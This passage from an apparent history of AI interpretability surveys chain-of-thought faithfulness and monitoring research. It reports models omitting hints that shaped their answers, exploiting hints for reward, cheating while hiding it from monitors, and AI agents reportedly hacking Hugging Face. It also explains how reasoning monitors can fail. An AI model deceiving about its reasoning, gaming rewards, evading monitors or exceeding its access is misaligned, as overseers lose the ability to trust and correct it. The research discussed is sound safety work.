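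### Two communities studying the same models

The researchers in this part of the history mostly call their work "mechanistic". *Mechanistic?* (2024), by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, found that people used the word in several ways. In the strictest sense, it means working out the causal steps by which a model produces its output. More loosely, it covers any study of a model's insides. It can also simply identify the author as a member of a community that formed around Olah's work and the concern that advanced AI might be dangerous.

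Researchers in natural language processing, the part of computer science concerned with human language, were studying the insides of language models before the newer community that maps concepts and circuits existed. They had held a regular workshop on the subject since 2018. They trained small classifiers to test whether a network's activity recorded grammar, and debated whether attention could serve as an explanation. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newer community sometimes overlooked or repeated this work, while its enthusiasm, funding and online forums attracted many new researchers.

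The history of the sparse autoencoder fits their account to some extent. Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse codes to model vision in 1996, and Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied a similar method to a language model in 2021, two years before Anthropic's paper. But the newer papers cite this earlier research. Separation between research communities would do more harm if it delayed a useful test. Researchers outside the mechanistic community showed in 2018 why an explanation method needs a comparison with a random network, yet Heap and colleagues were still recommending this comparison as a routine step in 2025.

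The division has since become less clear. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from AI companies, non-profit groups and universities. The new name "mechanistic interpretability", like "explainable AI", makes the subject look more recent than it is.

### Amodei's race

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a race between interpretability and the intelligence of the models. He thought that researchers might be able to do the equivalent of a brain scan on a model within five to ten years, but that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

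By one measure, researchers were keeping up, since their methods reached new commercial models quickly. Anthropic published its features for Claude 3 Sonnet eleven weeks after releasing the model, and Gurnee and colleagues ran some of their experiments on Claude Opus 4.6, which was about five months old. But the methods have not accounted for most of what happens inside a model. By late 2026 researchers did not even agree on what to count, and two at Anthropic had gone back to studying neurons.

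Amodei's target, however, is to detect most problems, which does not require a complete account. This is close to what DeepMind's team now works on, and the experiment with Sonnet 4.5 is a success of that kind. But to know that a method finds most problems, researchers would need to know how many there are, including the ones they have missed. They can plant a known number of faults in a model, as in the tests of feature attributions, but a method that finds planted faults may still miss those that arise in ordinary training.

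## Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models now write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text resembles MYCIN's explanations, but MYCIN printed the rules it was applying, whereas a language model may reach its answer in a way that its text does not describe. Researchers first used chains of thought to get better answers, and only later tested whether the text explained those answers.

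### Writing out the steps

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google (2022) found that large language models solved more problems if the prompt included a few worked examples. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples contained only answers. When they also contained the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On one set of school mathematics problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest models. It did not help models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters.

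Two further experiments suggested that the content of the text mattered. Models that wrote only a row of dots before answering did about as well as models that wrote nothing, so extra computing time alone was not enough. Writing the reasoning after the answer did not help either.

Wei and colleagues described a model's written reasoning as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but added that fully describing the model's computation remained an open question. They checked the reasoning behind 50 correct answers from one model and found it sound in 48, but this does not show that the model relied on that reasoning to reach its answers.

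Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought without examples in the prompt. This training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for a good final answer and does not directly grade the text before it (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*). Training therefore favours whatever text leads to good answers, whether or not a person could learn from it. The text has mostly stayed readable because the models first learned to write from human language.

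### Text that carries the computation

A transformer passes each token through its layers only once, so it can do only a limited number of steps in a row before producing the next token. It can then read that token back and build on it. Korbak and colleagues point out that any sufficiently long series of steps must therefore go through the text, which serves as the model's working memory.

If a model can compute the answer within its layers, its written reasoning may accompany that computation without contributing to it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for an answer the model reaches before it writes any reasoning.

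One way to tell the two cases apart is to change the text and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four, and the model had to find the share of the population who own at least four. It multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2 per cent. The researchers then changed 24 to 20 in its reasoning and let it continue. It calculated 6 per cent, which was not an option, and chose 4.67 per cent, so its answer to this question depended on the text.

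They also cut the reasoning short at different points and made the model answer immediately. The table shows how often each kind of edit changed the answer, averaged over the positions of the cut or mistake.

| Questions | Accuracy without / with reasoning | Answer changed after a cut | Answer changed after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 28% / 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic questions | 42% / 43% | 26% | 31% |
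| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68% / 71% | 12% | 21% |
| Easy school science | 96% / 96% | 2% | 7% |

On easy science questions, the model nearly always gave the same answer even when its reasoning was changed, so it probably had the answer before it wrote the reasoning, but on algebra it needed the text. The logic questions show that a model can depend on its reasoning without getting better answers from it.

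Two other tests checked for computation hidden behind the text. Replacing the reasoning with dots removed the gain in accuracy. Having another model reword the reasoning made almost no difference, so the original model was probably not storing useful information in its exact choice of words.

Larger models relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, where the researchers could control the difficulty, reliance on the text also fell as the models grew and as the sums got easier. Explanation lags here because a larger model no longer needs to write down steps that a smaller one would, so its text explains less of how it reached its answer. But these were not reasoning models, and on harder problems even a large model may have to write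 the steps down.

Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to see the model's real reasoning. Their tests show whether the answer depends on the text, but not whether the text is faithful. For example, a model might compare two job applicants by listing their strengths and choosing the one with the longer list. Deleting a few strengths would change the choice, so the answer depends on the text. But the model may have listed more strengths for one applicant because of their name, without mentioning the name. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports failures of this general kind, in which the model needed the reasoning to reach its answer but the reasoning did not inform a reader.

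### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can test whether written reasoning leaves out an influence by planting one themselves. In 2023, Miles Turpin, Julian Michael, Ethan Perez and Samuel Bowman biased their prompts, for instance by suggesting an answer or by arranging the example questions so that the position of the right answer followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but the models justified them on other grounds in their reasoning and did not mention the bias.

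In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint influenced its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so detail was not a sign of faithfulness. Training that rewarded correct answers improved the rates modestly, then stopped helping. When training led a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

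Young repeated the test in 2026 on twelve models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Young kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer and calculated

faithfulness rate = (switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switched answers)

There were 10,276 switched answers for the five kinds of hint that added text to the question. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. A second method first searched the reasoning for telling phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three other models. This method gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent.

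| Hint | Claude as judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the hint that gives a professor's opinion. The phrase search counted any mention of that opinion, whereas Young asked Claude whether the reasoning *depended* on the hint. Reasoning that mentions the professor but supports the answer on other grounds passes the first test but not the second. The percentages therefore depend partly on what a researcher counts as acknowledging a reason.

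The results from Young's and Chen's tests do not establish that reasoning became more faithful between 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test and 39 per cent in Chen's, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was different and the model may have been updated. Comparisons within Young's test are safer. In that test, a newer DeepSeek model scored higher than R1, and a newer model from Alibaba's Qwen family scored higher than an older one. The number of parameters active at a time had almost no relation to the score, although twelve models are too few to rule out a relation. Young's study is also a preprint by a single author.

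Someone who reads only the final answer will miss many influences that are visible in the reasoning. A simple keyword search found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a companion study of 10,506 cases, found no acknowledgement in either place in 11.8 per cent of them.

### Finding faults with an incomplete account

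Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, accept that chains of thought are incomplete but argue that they can still help catch misbehaviour. A second program can read the text and flag anything suspicious, even if the text doesn't mention every influence on the answer. Models that cheated in tests have written things like "Let's hack" before doing so.

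The results on hints are less damaging to this use than they first appear. Copying a hinted answer takes no long series of steps, so the model has no need to write anything about it. Planning a complicated cyberattack probably does. Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's *need* to write its reasoning down from its mere *tendency* to do so, and think that monitoring is more dependable when the need is there. On this view, reasoning is more likely to be faithful when

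- the task is too hard for the model to do without writing out steps,
- training has not rewarded the text for looking good, and
- the model has no incentive to hide what it is doing.

The first condition agrees with Lanham's results, but it ensures only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, and the incriminating part may be missing. Some harmful acts may also need little reasoning.

In 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught the activity had it been running. This gives some support to monitoring, but it is weaker evidence than an actual detection because it is the company's own judgement about what would have happened.

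A suspicious sentence gives an investigator something to test, as the heat map of the horse's tag did. Circuit tracing can sometimes check a stated reason against the steps inside the model. Finding no suspicious sentences is much weaker evidence, because a model can leave out its reasons, as the experiments with hints showed.

### Why the text may become harder to use

The main training of reasoning models doesn't require their text to remain readable. Korbak and colleagues worry that more reinforcement learning could make the text drift away from ordinary English, since the reward depends on the answer. Earlier experiments had found such drift in language models rewarded only for outcomes.

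Rewarding the text directly might make matters worse. If developers penalise a model whenever it writes that it intends to cheat, it can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. Training rewards both equally unless something else detects the cheating. Lipton warned in 2016 about rewarding explanations for satisfying people, and the same danger applies to the reasoning. Training the final answer to look acceptable may also change the reasoning indirectly, because much of the same network produces both. Korbak and colleagues declined to recommend showing chains of thought to all users because complaints about the content might push companies to clean it up.

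Some researchers are also developing architectures that can do more reasoning steps internally before writing anything. These could make models more efficient but remove the need for readable text.

In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had chains of thought that were substantially harder to monitor than those of its earlier models. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and Google DeepMind has said its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than past models, though it still considers the text legible and informative. OpenAI released Astra anyway, and Davies and Bearman think this suggests that reputational risk may not be enough to keep reasoning readable.

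### Horvitz and West on AI that builds AI

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL warned in *Science* in June 2026 that AI was becoming more opaque. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* quotes their phrase "narrowing window to understand AI". Their warning is based partly on AI systems that design and refine other AI systems, and on AI's growing ability to model people, including their fears and need to belong. They call for better measures and propose that systems that help build AI should produce explanations people can examine.

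AlexNet's designers could at least say why they had chosen its layers. If the first trend leads to AI systems making those choices, people may lose that knowledge. Swartout's XPLAIN shows that a program can build another program and keep an accurate record of its reasons. A language model that designs a network might instead give reasons as incomplete as those in the hint experiments, so people would still have to test its claims, for example by removing a component and measuring the effect.

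The second trend makes explanations riskier to rely on, because a system that can predict what will reassure someone can produce a reassuring explanation whether or not it is true.

It is less clear that human understanding of AI is shrinking, as TechRadar summarises the argument. Researchers can now find and change intermediate steps in commercial language models, which nobody could do with AlexNet in 2012. What may be shrinking is the share of a model's behaviour that anyone can account for, but no agreed measure of that share exists. This is a good reason to want better measures. Davies and Bearman propose five things for companies to report about chains of thought:

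- whether qualified outsiders can see the text and relevant details of the architecture,
- how easily a person can follow the text,
- how it scores on tests of faithfulness,
- how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses, and
- how much better the monitor does with the text than by watching the model's actions alone.

They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each left out some of these, though at least one company had reported each item. Most of the figures came from the companies' own private tests, so outsiders could not repeat the tests or easily compare the companies.

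### Sarkar on a race that explanation may never win

In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022), Advait Sarkar of Microsoft Research doubts that explanation can keep up with models at all. Sarkar argues that people can absorb only so much information from an explanation, however large the model is. As models grow, explanations must leave out more and become further removed from the computation. Access to the weights does not solve this, because somebody still has to summarise them. People cannot read all the training data either. Sarkar calculates that a thousand people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to get through GPT-3's.

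This argument is correct about complete explanations, but many useful explanations do not have to get longer as the model grows. "You would have got the loan with one fewer late payment" is equally short for a formula with three weights and a network with a billion. Sarkar's own example of fluids also weakens the argument. Engineers can predict many flows accurately with equations that ignore individual molecules, so an explanation can leave out nearly all the detail without being wrong. This works because fluids behave regularly on a larger scale. Whether large language models do so to the same degree is unknown, and the autoencoders left more unexplained in larger models, which gives some reason for doubt.

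Sarkar nevertheless thinks the lag in explanation research matters less than it seems. People cannot inspect one another's brains, yet an employee who says "my bus was cancelled" has explained being late well enough. Astronomers accurately predicted the planets' movements for centuries with a theory that wrongly put the Earth at the centre. Explanations also cost money and take computing time, and most uses of AI are mundane. Studies of media recommendations and search suggestions found that people seldom wanted an explanation and that reading one could take more effort than it was worth.

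The comparison with people is only partly reassuring. An employer can check whether the bus was cancelled, and knows from experience that cancelled buses make people late. A reader often can't check a language model's stated reason in the same way, or judge from experience whether it would lead to the answer. The tests with hints also show that a sensible reason may not be the one that influenced the answer. Accuracy is not enough reassurance either, as the pneumonia network showed.

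Sarkar's point about mundane uses is stronger, and it fits products such as Google's photo search. But he also observes that larger models tend to be more general, so the same model may do both low-risk and high-risk work. If a company decides its model needs no explanation because most people use it to tidy up emails, someone who uses it to assess a loan won't get an explanation either.
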